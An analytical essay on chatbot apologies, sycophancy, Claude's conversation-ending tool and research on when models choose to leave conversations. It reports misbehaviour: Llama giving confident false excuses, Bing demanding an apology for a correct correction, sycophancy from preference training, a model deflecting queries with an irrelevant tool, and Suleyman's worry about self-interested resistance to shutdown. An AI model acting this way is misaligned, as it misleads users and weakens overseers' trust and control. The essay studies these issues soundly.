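Anthropic's changes in January 2026 also offer an indirect test, because the company removed the line from the prompt for Opus 4.5 and kept it for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on the same day. Somebody with a large collection of hostile conversations with all three models could compare those from before and after that date. If requests for kindness became rarer only in Opus 4.5, the instruction was probably responsible for many of them. If they continued at the same rate, training is a better explanation.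 The test is imperfect because Anthropic added the new passage about mistakes and criticism at the same time, but both changes concern the same kind of conversation.

An instruction may also lose influence as a conversation gets longer. Anthropic adds reminders because, according to its prompts from late 2025, Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". Quarrels often develop over many messages, so the instruction about rude users may be weakest by the time it applies.

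Vendors sometimes use the system prompt to correct a habit that the model acquired in training. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, argues that prompts have to account for a model's quirks, and that these quirks change from one version to the next. For example, Anthropic told Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". It left this instruction out of the prompt for Opus 4.7 and restored it for Fable 5.1, presumably because it bans these words only when a model overuses them.

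The warnings against excessive apology and self-abasement may have a similar origin, since a company has little reason to warn a model against grovelling unless it has seen the model grovel or expects it to. If so, training had made Claude too apologetic, and the firmer replies users got came largely from the prompt.

In other cases, the prompt describes what the model would do anyway. Anthropic also trains Claude on a constitution, a document that describes the character the company wants it to have, so the same attitude to insults can come from both training and the prompt. Deleting a sentence from the prompt would then change very little. In January 2026, Anthropic removed Opus 4.5's permission to insist on kindness from the prompt, but the model may have continued to do so.

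## Safety tuning, stock apologies and deflections

If neither a stored message nor an instruction explains a stock apology, training may have made that wording so likely that the model rarely writes anything else.

### How a preference becomes a stock phrase

After the first stage of training, a model can answer a complaint in many ways because it has learned from customer-service emails, forum arguments and novels. It might correct the mistake, defend its answer or make a joke. Safety tuning narrows that range. In one common method, the model writes several replies to the same message and raters choose the one they prefer. The company then trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict which replies raters will prefer, and adjusts the chatbot to make those replies more likely.

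Suppose that a user writes, "That's wrong. You're useless." Here are two invented candidate replies:

- **A:** "I apologise for the confusion. Let me try again."
- **B:** "I think the date is right. Which source are you using?"

Before tuning, the model writes B four times as often as A. The raters slightly prefer A, choosing it in 60% of comparisons (odds of 1.5 to 1). If each round of training multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5, the probabilities change as follows.

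| Rounds of training | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 65% | 35% |
| 10 | 94% | 6% |

The raters preferred B in two comparisons out of five, yet the model now almost never writes it. Training keeps pushing the model towards the reply with the higher score rather than reproducing the 60:40 split.

Companies usually limit how far tuning can move the model from its starting point. In the standard formula, a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score and β sets how strict the limit is. A 60:40 preference corresponds to a score difference of ln 1.5, so a β of 0.1 gives the same result as ten rounds in the table. A larger β preserves more of the original variety.

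Reply A also has the advantage of fitting almost any complaint. The same words can earn a good score after a wrong date, a broken program or a dull poem, so training can reinforce them across thousands of conversations, whereas B only makes sense in an argument about a date. A is also hard to mark down, because an apology for "the confusion" contains no claim a rater could check.

Exact repetition requires every token in the phrase to be likely. If a model gives each token of a twelve-token sentence a probability of 90%, it will write the whole sentence word for word about 28% of the time. At 99% per token, the figure is about 89%. A fairly small shift in the probabilities can therefore make a familiar phrase look like a stored message, as with GPT-4's verbatim refusals.

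Stock phrases can come from sources other than raters' preferences. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes training Claude on documents that reflect its constitution, on example answers to difficult questions and on tasks with rewards. If many of the example answers open with the same apology, Claude can learn it by imitation. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the constitution to generate training data and to rank responses. Someone who sees only the finished chatbot can't tell which of these steps produced a particular phrase.

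Stock deflections can develop in the same way. For example, if raters liked "I understand your frustration" as a reply to angry customers, a chatbot may start saying it to calm ones too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) warns that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often changes its broader understanding of itself. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the user. Claude might conclude from such a rule that it is an entity that "cares more about covering myself" than about meeting the user's needs. The document presents this as Anthropic's current understanding and gives no measurements for the example.

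### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Several passages in the constitution bear on rude or critical users. Askell and colleagues want Claude to take ownership of its mistakes and learn from them without "self-flagellation", but in that passage they don't tell it to apologise. They also want it to be able to "set appropriate boundaries in interactions it finds distressing", and to feel free to rebuff attempts to destabilise its sense of self. But in professional settings, Claude should often keep minor emotional reactions to itself unless someone asks about them.

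Other passages protect the user. Claude should not be condescending or lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance. It should preserve users' basic dignity even if the business that deploys it tells it to demean them. It should never manipulate users against their own interests, for example by threatening them or exploiting their emotions.

A calm request to stop the insults fits these passages well, but a demand for an apology does not, because it tells the user how to behave and comes close to a lecture. If Claude also refused to continue until the user apologised, the demand would start to look like a threat. But the constitution lets Claude judge which boundaries are appropriate, and a model can judge badly. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

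OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is its Model Spec. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), a third-party research log, quotes a passage from the February 2025 version on sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Under this passage, the assistant "may politely push back" if a request conflicts with established principles or the user's best interests. The Decoder quotes another line, under which the model should be like "a firm sounding board" and not a sponge that hands out praise.

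These two lines from OpenAI are about requests and ideas, not insults. A rude request for help with a spreadsheet doesn't conflict with a principle, so neither line gives the model a reason to object to the rudeness. Both lines justify firmness by what is good for the user. Anthropic adds Claude's own wellbeing as a justification, since its sentence about boundaries appears in a passage on that subject. A chatbot that asks for respect on its own behalf is therefore closer to Anthropic's text than to OpenAI's lines.

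OpenAI keeps revising the Model Spec, so anyone judging a ChatGPT conversation from late 2026 should look up the version in force at the time. The Spec also describes a goal that the models may not have reached. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Spec a "north star" and introduce tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it.

### What a chatbot's apology lacks

The philosophers Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* (2025) that a chatbot can produce the words of an apology but cannot actually apologise. One of their examples is a November 2024 conversation with Meta's Llama. When the user asked for links to its sources, Llama replied that it couldn't provide them, with an apology for "any inconvenience this may cause". The user asked why, and Llama cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse particular sources, then repeated the same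 apology. After the user objected that these excuses made no sense, Llama withdrew them, gave a new explanation and added an apology for the confusion.

Magnus and colleagues consider the last apology less formulaic than the first two because it acknowledges what went wrong in that exchange. The new explanation may still be false. Llama now claimed that its training data contained no web addresses and that it had instructions not to give direct links, but it had offered the copyright excuse just as confidently.

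Magnus and colleagues start from the categorical apology, the philosopher Nick Smith's term for the most serious kind. Smith lists twelve features of such an apology. Among them, the person apologising sets out what happened, accepts responsibility, recognises the victim as a moral agent, commits to change and sincerely feels regret. A recorded message that apologises for a long wait on the phone has very few of these features, and Magnus and colleagues call it a rote apology. They argue that a chatbot's apology is never more than a rote apology, however well it fits the conversation.

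The linguistic reason is that apologising is an act, like a judge giving a verdict, and it requires attitudes about oneself. A model writes "I'm sorry" because people in its training data wrote it, and repeating their words doesn't give it their attitudes. The moral reason is that an apology commits the speaker to behaving differently, and Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots cannot make such commitments. Even if a chatbot performed better after apologising, that would not show that the apology expressed a decision to improve.

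Magnus and colleagues also consider whether users could pretend that a chatbot's apology is real. Some philosophers defend this approach for factual statements. A user can treat a chatbot's sentence about Peru as if somebody had asserted it, then check whether it is true. Magnus and colleagues reply that pretending an apology is real usually tells the user only about an imaginary speaker, not about the world. They allow an exception for a chatbot that apologised more profusely for serious errors and did not apologise when it had made none, because its apologies would be informative even if nobody meant them.

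Magnus and colleagues argue that current chatbots don't meet that condition because they tend to apologise whenever a user expresses a grievance, justified or not. This seems to me the most useful part of the argument for judging an episode, since it doesn't depend on the disputed question of whether language models have beliefs. The tendency is also easy to test by complaining about a correct answer. The paper illustrates it with a handful of conversations from 2023 and 2024, too few to show how often newer models do it.

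### Can a chatbot demand an apology?

Much of this argument also applies to a chatbot that demands an apology. Demanding an apology means accusing someone of a wrong and holding them responsible for it. If a model has no beliefs or intentions, it can write the accusation but cannot make it in this full sense. It could not properly accept the apology either. Magnus and colleagues argue that accepting an apology means treating the other person as accountable and able to commit to better behaviour. A chatbot that keeps nothing from the conversation after it ends would struggle to do that.

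Only a moral agent can apologise, but a creature can be wronged without being one. Smith imagines apologising to his dog for neglecting it, and he thinks the apology would mean something to him even though the dog couldn't take part in the exchange. Magnus and colleagues accept that a user's apology to a chatbot might be meaningful in a similar way. If insults could harm a chatbot, a user might owe it an apology it couldn't demand. Askell and colleagues describe Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain, so Anthropic doesn't claim to know whether insults could harm it.

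Like an apology, a demand for one can be informative. If a chatbot demanded an apology only after serious abuse, users could infer something about their own conduct from the demand. But Bing demanded one after a user merely corrected it about the date, so its demand was as poorly connected to the facts as an automatic apology for a correct answer. The wording of the demand is therefore not evidence that the user did anything wrong or that the model was hurt.

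### Which apologies users prefer

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz also worked on *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on how people respond to these messages. The team registered its plan in advance and recruited 195 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They treated the first 20 responses as a pilot and excluded 13 people for failed attention checks or poor answers, which left 162.

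Participants read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot got the time of a reservation wrong. In another, it suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who then asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. In a third, it invented an academic reference. After each error, participants saw two possible apologies and chose the better one. Each person made nine choices, covering every pair of apology types for every error, plus an attention check.

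The researchers wrote three kinds of apology. For the reservation, the rote version was "I'm sorry". The explanatory version added that the chatbot had not accounted for the time zone. The empathic version began "I'm so sorry" and mentioned the confusion and inconvenience. The same correction followed each, so only the apology varied.

| Error | Ranking, from most to least preferred | Statistically significant preferences |
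|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | Between every pair |
| Gender bias | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over explanatory; empathic over rote |
| Invented reference | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |
| All errors together | Explanatory, empathic, rote | Between every pair |

The ranking for the invented reference looks the same as for the reservation, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. The result closest to significance was a preference for explanatory over rote apologies, with a p-value of 0.04. Ashktorab and colleagues required a value below about 0.017 because they made three comparisons for each error.

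In the bias conversation, the explanatory apology gave stereotypes in the chatbot's training data as the cause, which some participants read as an excuse. Across all three errors, about 12% of those who rejected an explanatory apology complained that it made excuses or shifted blame. An apology can therefore work as a deflection even when it gives a reason and begins with "I'm sorry".

Participants liked rote apologies least overall. If the people who rate practice answers have similar tastes, training ought to favour explanations over a bare "I'm sorry", yet chatbots still produce stock apologies. One possible reason is that the explanations in the experiment were true within the story, because the researchers had written them. A real model often cannot identify why it made a mistake, so its explanation may contain a new error that a rater can mark down. If raters can't check the explanation,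 training could instead reward a plausible excuse, like Llama's claim about copyright. The experiment didn't test either possibility.

The study is also weak evidence about angry users, because the researchers deliberately kept the conversations neutral. Every option included an apology, so the results don't show whether participants would have preferred a correction without one. Some might have, since 61% of those who chose the rote version liked that it was short and direct.

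### From too agreeable to too firm

To judge how a model answers criticism, we need to know whether the criticism is correct. If the model's original answer was right, an apology is needless, and dropping the answer is worse because the user leaves with a mistake. If the answer was wrong, the model fails by defending it. In either case, it can also fail by lecturing the user about their tone. A model that always apologises and gives way would get top marks on a test that includes only justified complaints, so a fair test must include unjustified ones too.

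Preference training can teach chatbots to concede because people like agreement. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* describes a 2026 Stanford study in *Science* in which people rated sycophantic responses as more trustworthy and said they would be more likely to use the sycophantic AI again. They also became more convinced that they were right in a conflict with another person, and less willing to apologise. The study did not test how models respond to criticism, but if raters share these reactions, they will tend to reward a chatbot that concedes too easily.

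In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the replies were too flattering. In *Openai chatgpt gpt 4o update sycophantic*, the company attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It planned to change its training methods and system prompts to make the model less sycophantic.

Such a correction could make a model too firm. In the invented example, raters might now prefer B because A would have abandoned a correct date. The reward model is supposed to learn that the chatbot should stand by correct answers, but it might instead learn something simpler, such as that replies without an apology score well. The chatbot would then also defend wrong dates. Its tone could change for a similar reason. If training discourages apologies and reassurance without rewarding anything in their place, the chatbot may reply with a one-line correction that the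 user finds cold. In experiments on leaving conversations, some models even left after a user corrected them, although that doesn't show that training against sycophancy was the cause.

Reducing sycophancy may make replies curt, which is a reasonable suggestion but not yet established. OpenAI's statement describes what it planned to change, and Anthropic's remark about narrow training having broad effects is not a measurement of tone. A direct test would give a model the same justified and unjustified complaints before and after the correction, using the same system prompt. ChatGPT users could not run that test themselves. If OpenAI changed the training and the system prompt together, as it planned, either could have caused firmer replies afterwards.

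## Giving the model a way to end the conversation

A user can ignore a chatbot's request for respect and keep typing. In August 2025, Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models a tool that ends the conversation.

### What the user sees

Anthropic intended the tool for rare, extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive behaviour in its consumer chat apps. Claude may use it only when several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or when the user explicitly asks Claude to end the chat. Anthropic tells Claude not to use the tool if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.

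When Claude ends a chat, the notice "Claude has ended this chat" appears, and the user can no longer send new messages in that conversation. Their other conversations stay open, and they can start a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message, which creates a new branch of the closed conversation. Someone who spent three hours on a report and then swore at Claude until it closed the chat could edit a message from before the insults and continue from there.

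Anthropic illustrated the feature with a chat in which the user asked Claude to demonstrate it. Claude explained that the closure would be permanent, asked the user to confirm, and then closed the chat. A screenshot of only the final notice would look the same as one from an abusive conversation, so the notice alone is not evidence that the user did anything wrong.

### Where Claude has the tool

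The August 2025 announcement covered only the consumer chat apps. By October 2026, Claude could also end conversations in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to a company statement in Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*. Anthropic must have extended the feature during the almost fourteen months between the two statements, so the feature may or may not explain why a Claude Code session stopped in that period.

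The current list of models with the tool is harder to establish. The October statement refers to "Claude models" without listing them. Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026) still named only Opus 4 and 4.1 that month, but Fable 5 had the tool in June, and Fable 5.1 described rules for it in September.

For other models, the published system prompts can't settle the question, because they leave out the tool descriptions. Users can ask their model to list all its tools and copy each description exactly, as Willison did, although the answer may be wrong.

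### What the vendor decides and what the model decides

Anthropic supplies the tool and the conditions for using it, and the model judges whether a conversation meets them. Suppose a user asks for a cover letter, dislikes it and starts sending insults. Anthropic's software has already given the model a description of the tool, so after the tenth insult the model can write either another reply or a request to close the chat.

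The model's choice depends on whether it interprets the insults as abuse or angry feedback, and on whether it counts an offer to rewrite the letter as an attempt at redirection. It also has to assess whether the user could be in danger.

A single ending can therefore have several causes. A developer wrote the notice, Anthropic provided the exit and described when to use it, and the model chose the moment and composed any farewell. This makes the ending partly scripted and partly emergent. Anthropic's rules don't specify how many insults are too many, and training affects the model's part, so two models with the same tool and rules may respond differently to the same insults.

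The model may also have instructions that outsiders haven't seen. Anthropic says it might give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific issues, including tool integrations, and that Claude should prioritise them over more general forms of helpfulness. An unexpected end to a conversation could result from such a guideline or from the model's own misjudgement.

The exception for people at risk is probably the hardest condition to apply. Anthropic mentions attempts to get information that would enable large-scale violence among the harmful uses that led to the feature, so the tool seems meant for users who persist with such requests. But such a user might also be at imminent risk of harming others, in which case Claude is supposed to keep the conversation open.

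Even a very accurate model could close many chats by mistake, because extreme abuse is rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations justify an ending. The model ends 90 of them, but it also wrongly ends one in 10,000 of the rest, or about 100 conversations. More than half of all endings would then be mistakes. If Anthropic required more failed redirections before an ending, Claude would close fewer chats by mistake but leave more abusive ones open.

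The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes an early test in 2025 that tried to provoke the model into ending a conversation, but it "just kept chatting and refused to hang up". A high threshold for using the tool could explain this, but so could the model overlooking its instructions.

### The ban on cruelty toward models

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would forbid "sustained and needless" abuse or cruelty toward its models. In a statement quoted by Hindustan Times, the company says the rule is for extreme cases where users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The rule exempts ordinary frustration and pushback, dark creative themes, and the testing and study of models.

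The clearest violation would be a user who came back every evening only to degrade the model, because that is both persistent and purposeless. The violation is less clear when someone swears at Claude for an hour because its code keeps crashing, which has an obvious purpose, or types one insult for fun, which isn't persistent.

The exemptions are in the announcement but not in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, where the ban is a single line in a list of prohibited conduct. A user who insults Claude as part of an experiment therefore has to rely on the company's stated intention and on the word "needless". Other rules in the policy do include exemptions, for example for authorised security research. A separate rule forbids jailbreaking (getting a model to produce harmful output despite its safeguards) unless Anthropic has authorised it in advance.

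Ending conversations remains the main way of enforcing the ban, but Anthropic has other options. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, observes that the available wording doesn't explicitly mention banning users. However, the policy's general terms allow Anthropic to warn users or limit, suspend or terminate their access if it suspects any violation. Tom's Guide notes that the company has not said occasional profanity will lead to an account ban.

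Infobae distinguishes between the ban on cruelty and the tool that enforces it by ending chats. Claude can also end a chat when a user persists with harmful requests or asks it to, so a closed chat doesn't prove that someone broke the ban.

The ban also covers people who use Claude through another company's product, where Claude may not have the tool. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), by the law firm Marks & Clerk, warns that a business with a customer-facing chatbot built on Claude may be put at risk by its users' behaviour. If the chatbot can't close a conversation, Anthropic's remaining sanctions could affect the business's access to Claude. The firm advises these businesses to check whether their terms of use cover this conduct.

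Tom's Guide described the rule after it took effect on 12 November, but gave no example of a conversation that Claude had ended under it. The article therefore doesn't show how strictly Claude applies the rule.

### Precaution under uncertainty

Anthropic developed the tool mainly as part of its work on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people could harm. The company is uncertain about Claude's moral status, so it wants to find inexpensive ways to reduce any harm to the model. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 before release had also suggested that the model tended to avoid harmful conversations.

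This argument compares expected harms. Suppose ending the conversation causes an abusive user one minute of annoyance, and continuing it has a 1% chance of harming the model. Ending it is then worthwhile if the possible harm is more than a hundred times as bad as the annoyance. We can disagree about the numbers and still accept the reasoning.

Asked to explain the ban for the Marks & Clerk article, Claude argued similarly that ignoring a moral status that turned out to be real could do significant harm, while a narrow rule has little downside today. Claude's answer isn't independent support for the argument, because Anthropic trained it on a constitution that expresses the same uncertainty about moral status.

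This reasoning has no obvious stopping point, because even a tiny probability of a large enough harm could justify very burdensome measures. Anthropic avoids this problem by looking only for measures that impose little burden. But the features that keep the tool from inconveniencing users much also make it weak protection for the model. Someone who wants to continue can edit an earlier message and send another insult a few seconds later, so the tool would help mainly when the user loses interest after the chat closes.

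Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* calls it awkward that the company can't say whether Claude is a person but will enforce politeness on its behalf. These positions are consistent, because the rule is a precaution, and precautions are taken before the facts are known. The rule also requires much less than politeness, since users can be rude without being persistently cruel.

The ban followed a public controversy about whether models can feel pain. According to Hindustan Times, a September 2026 study tested 25 models with public weights and reported that all of them responded to a "pain vector". Someone then built an "AI torture chamber" in which models produced lines such as "I feel it in the hollow of my ribs", according to Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026).

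That sentence is poor evidence of suffering, because a language model has no ribs and was trained on a lot of human writing about pain. According to Engadget, Anthropic didn't mention the project in its update, so the connection with the ban is a guess. The policy also applies only to Anthropic's own products, so it couldn't have protected the models in the study.

Engadget also quotes the journalist Kat Tenbarge, who expects large technology companies to moderate violence against AI before they moderate violence against women and minorities. Anthropic's written rules don't fit this description, because the same list forbids users to bully, harass or humiliate people, whether or not the conduct is sustained or needless. But Tenbarge is criticising the industry's priorities, and a written rule doesn't show how much effort a company puts into enforcing it.

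### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, criticised what Anthropic teaches Claude about itself in a September 2026 essay. CBS News quotes his claim that Anthropic is effectively "training Claude that it may be conscious". He also argues that Anthropic is training Claude to think it is entitled to legal rights. He says controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity is already an immense challenge, and "may well be impossible" if it believes it may be conscious.

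This objection doesn't depend on whether Claude is conscious. A model could learn to behave like a being with its own interests, and in human writing, such beings often resist being switched off. Claude's constitution warns that narrow training can have broad effects, which supports part of the argument. If Claude learns to leave conversations for its own sake, it might also learn to put its own interests first when the stakes are much higher.

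One reply is that the tool gives Claude little power. It ends only one conversation, the user can continue in a new branch, and Anthropic can remove the tool at any time. If a model does have an aversion to abuse, giving it a visible, company-approved exit may also be safer than letting it act on that aversion in some other way.

Microsoft's own chatbot Bing ended conversations in 2023 without any claim about its welfare, so a company can let a chatbot end conversations without telling it that it may be conscious. Suleyman's objection is therefore stronger against Anthropic's reasons for the tool than against the tool itself.

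A company could test how much those reasons matter by training two versions of a model, one with documents that discuss its possible moral status and one without, and comparing how they respond to correction or to an instruction to shut down.

Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as "very uncomfortable" about people who ascribe religious force to AI models or surrender human judgement to them, which he calls a real safety issue. He is worried about how people treat models, whereas Suleyman is worried about what a model learns about itself. Letting Claude end a chat does give it a small decision that people would otherwise make, but users can largely undo that decision by editing an earlier message.

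### Limits for the user's sake

Another argument for letting a model end conversations doesn't depend on what the model is. Vice points out that in a face-to-face discussion, the other person can walk away. A chatbot that always answers lets someone keep talking for as long as they like. Vice connects this with "AI psychosis", its term for a feedback loop that begins to disturb a user's sense of self or reality.

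This is a good argument for some kind of limit, but it doesn't fit Claude's tool very well. Someone who spends forty hours discussing their own genius with a chatbot may stay polite and never request anything harmful, so the conditions for ending the conversation wouldn't be met. If the user's state became dangerous, the exception for people at risk could require Claude to continue the conversation. A limit on session length, like the one Microsoft set for Bing, would be more useful here.

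One reason Claude gave the Marks & Clerk author is that practising cruelty on something humanlike may affect how people treat each other. That effect could be harmful, but it could also be beneficial if people insult a chatbot instead of a colleague.

Some evidence suggests that angry conversations are less productive. Searchable, which sells an AI visibility platform, analysed more than 8 million messages that a panel of American users sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. Tom's Guide reports that the chatbot's next reply resolved 24% of complaints containing swearing or insults, compared with 35% of complaints in plain language. By the end of the conversation, 35% of the abusive complaints and 24% of the others were still unresolved.

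We can't conclude from these figures that insults make the answers worse, because people are more likely to swear when a task is already going badly. The panel members had also chosen to take part, and an AI model judged whether each complaint had been resolved.

The data also suggest that many angry users have a real problem. Failures to follow instructions triggered 19% of the derogatory messages, incorrect answers 18% and misunderstood requests 15%. Closing the chat might spare these users a pointless argument, but it would leave the original problem unsolved.

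### The complaint about an unclear standard

Protos objects, in a hostile tone, that Claude can cut off paying customers whom it "brands" as persistently abusive. The complaint is reasonable, because a program judges whether customers have misused a service they pay for, and they can't look up exactly what counts as misuse. Anthropic has not published a comprehensive definition of abuse, according to Hindustan Times, and it didn't immediately answer when CBS News asked what counts as abusive or cruel.

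This uncertainty could affect many people. In Searchable's panel, 33% of users had sent a chatbot at least one swear word, insult or slur during the year. Most of them are probably not at risk under a rule against sustained and needless cruelty, but they have to interpret those words themselves.

Anthropic could reply that users lose very little, because they can open a new chat or return to an earlier message. A precise threshold would also have disadvantages. If Claude tolerated exactly nine insults, a hostile user could stop at nine and start again the next day, while a frustrated user with a broken program might reach ten without meaning harm.

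Bars also remove abusive customers without a written definition of abuse, but the customer can usually ask why and speak to a manager. Anthropic could address much of the complaint by publishing a few examples of conversations that Claude should end and similar ones that it should continue.

### Choices for a vendor

A vendor that wants its chatbot to end conversations must first settle who makes the decision.

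| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A message counter | Users can predict the ending | It also stops productive conversations |
| A classifier | The vendor can adjust the threshold without retraining the model | It may react to a phrase and miss the context |
| The model | It can take the whole conversation into account | It may judge similar conversations differently |
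| A human reviewer | A person can explain the decision and answer for it | Review is slow, and someone has to read private messages |

A vendor can also combine these methods, for example by having a classifier check each ending the model proposes. If the classifier stopped nine out of ten wrongful endings in the earlier calculation, they would fall from 100 to about 10 per million conversations. The classifier would probably block some justified endings too.

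A warning gives the user a chance to change their behaviour or clear up a misunderstanding. If Claude mistakes insulting dialogue from someone's novel for abuse, the writer can explain. But many more people will see warnings than endings, and some of them will only have complained.

If a user may be about to hurt themselves, Anthropic prefers to risk leaving an abusive chat open, because cutting off someone in crisis would be much worse. A user could exploit this by pretending to be suicidal, but continuing to answer would do the vendor little harm. A vendor with human staff could instead transfer the conversation to a person, if one is available at that hour.

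Vendors should also let users keep their work. Claude's users can branch from an earlier message, but a chatbot without that feature should at least keep the old conversation readable. In a programming tool, ending the session could leave a change to someone's files half-finished. The software could let the model finish or undo the change first.

Anthropic asks users to report surprising endings through the feedback buttons. These reports may help improve the feature, but they aren't appeals, because Anthropic doesn't promise to review the decision or reopen the chat. An appeal matters less when the user can start a new chat immediately. If a vendor also suspends accounts after repeated endings, it should have a person check the conversations first, since some endings may have been mistakes.

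Finally, the vendor has to decide what to tell the user about why the conversation ended. The notice "Chat ended by Claude" doesn't give a reason. The software could require the model to select one whenever it uses the tool, such as repeated abuse, persistent harmful requests or the user's own request, and could display it in the notice. The selected reason might not be the actual cause, because a model can be wrong about why it did something, but the user could compare it with the conversation.

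## Experiments on when models choose to leave

Anthropic restricts Claude's conversation-ending tool to extreme cases, so its use in the app is weak evidence of when a model would leave if it could choose more freely. Researchers have tested this by giving models a way to leave, often with few conditions, and recording when they use it.

Ensign and colleagues published the most detailed of these experiments in August 2025, the same month Anthropic announced the tool. Two of the three researchers had ties to the company. Danielle Ensign, who ran all the experiments, was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Kyle Fish, who mentored the project, worked at Anthropic. The company had a stake in the question because the tool is easier to justify if models are found to use an exit. Outsiders can check the work because the team used only publicly accessible models and released its code and data.

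### Three ways to offer an exit

One way to let a model leave is to give it a tool, as in Claude's case. The team's description said the model could call the tool if it "would prefer to switch to a new interaction". This text stays in the system prompt throughout the conversation, which can make a model leave more often if it takes the text as a hint that it should, or less often if it loses track of the option in a long conversation. A model might also misunderstand what the tool does. The description explained that using the tool would not affect the current conversation, but Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, once called it 13 times before it stopped and wrote the story the user wanted.

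Models without training in tool use can instead write a set string, SWITCHCONVERSATION, at any point in a reply. This offer also appears in the system prompt, so it has the same two weaknesses. Writing a code word to trigger an action may also be unfamiliar to a model.

The team also asked models directly, inserting a message after each reply that announced a pause for a "well-being check". The message told the model to answer with one symbol if it had felt "disrespected, upset, uncomfortable" or would simply prefer to switch, and with another if it was happy to continue. The team deleted the question and answer before the conversation went on. A model can't lose track of an offer repeated after every reply, but the question suggests bad feelings, and a program that continues text may produce an answer that matches the suggestion.

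The order of the two options can greatly affect how often a model leaves. On 59 harmless prompts, the small model Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B chose to leave 59% of the time when leaving was listed first and 11% of the time when continuing was listed first.

The inserted question also produced false exits, in which the model mistook the question for part of the user's task. It sometimes treated the question as the next text to translate, or as a document the user had asked it to summarize but forgotten to attach. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations, Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to leave than to stay at 8,319 points, and 1,852 of these (22%) were false exits. The researchers caught only 166 of them when they let the model reason and then confirm its choice.

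Rewording the offer of an exit mostly changed how often a model left, while switching to another method of offering it also changed which prompts led the model to leave. Ensign and colleagues could not explain the difference between methods. A claim that a model tends to leave a certain kind of conversation therefore needs to include how the researchers offered the exit.

In one control test, the team gave Qwen2.5-7B a tool that only produced a random word, and the model used it "to deflect the query". If a model can use even an irrelevant tool to avoid answering, its use of an exit tool doesn't necessarily express a wish to leave.

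### Exits from real conversations

WildChat contains a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in return for free access. Ensign and colleagues used a quarter of the 409,938 English ones, along with ShareGPT, which has 95,000 ChatGPT logs that users had shared online. At every user message, they gave the original conversation up to that point to a model different from the original and had it write the next reply. The models they tested this way were Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2B and GLM-4-32B, which all have public weights.

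A conversation counted as an exit if the model left at any point, so longer conversations gave the model more chances to leave. For example, a model with a 1% chance of leaving at each turn would leave about 18% of 20-turn conversations.

The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model, the method and the dataset. Ensign and colleagues think these rates overstate how often models would leave in real-world use. Besides the false exits, they found that models leave more often when another model wrote the earlier replies, which could inflate the rates by up to four times. After correcting for both, they estimate a real-world rate of 0.06% to 7%.

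They do not spell out the calculation, but two versions of it are plausible.

| Step | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw result | 0.28% | 32% |
| Divide by 4 | 0.07% | 8% |
| Then multiply by 0.78 | 0.055% | 6.2% |
| Or instead divide by 1.22 | 0.057% | 6.6% |
| Published estimate | 0.06% | 7% |

If 22% of the recorded exits were false, 78% were genuine, so the natural correction is to multiply the recorded rates by 0.78, which gives roughly 0.05% to 6%. Dividing by 1.22 matches the published range after rounding, but it treats the false exits as 22% of the genuine ones instead of 22% of the total.

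This discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in the corrections. The 22% comes from testing one model on one dataset with the inserted question, and it shouldn't apply to exits by tool or string. The factor of four is the largest inflation the team expected, so for some models the true rate may be much closer to the raw one. The 7% is the highest raw rate after the strongest correction, so it is not an upper limit on how often models would leave.

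### BailBench and its missing quarrels

Real conversations were a poor basis for comparing many models, partly because they were repetitive. In WildChat, 728 of the conversations that Qwen2.5-7B left were about fish dying from farts, probably all from one user. The team therefore sorted the model's exits into types, added categories from an existing collection of harmful requests, and built BailBench, a test with ten prompts in each of 163 categories. DeepSeek's R1 model wrote the prompts, and the researchers selected and edited them. Each tested model answered every prompt ten times per exit method, for 16,300 answers per method.

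The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for models with public weights. Harmful requests made up 1,460 of the 1,630 prompts (90%), so these medians mainly describe reactions to such requests and don't estimate how often people would see a model leave in everyday use. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is too small to support a claim about the companies, given how much rates varied between models and methods.

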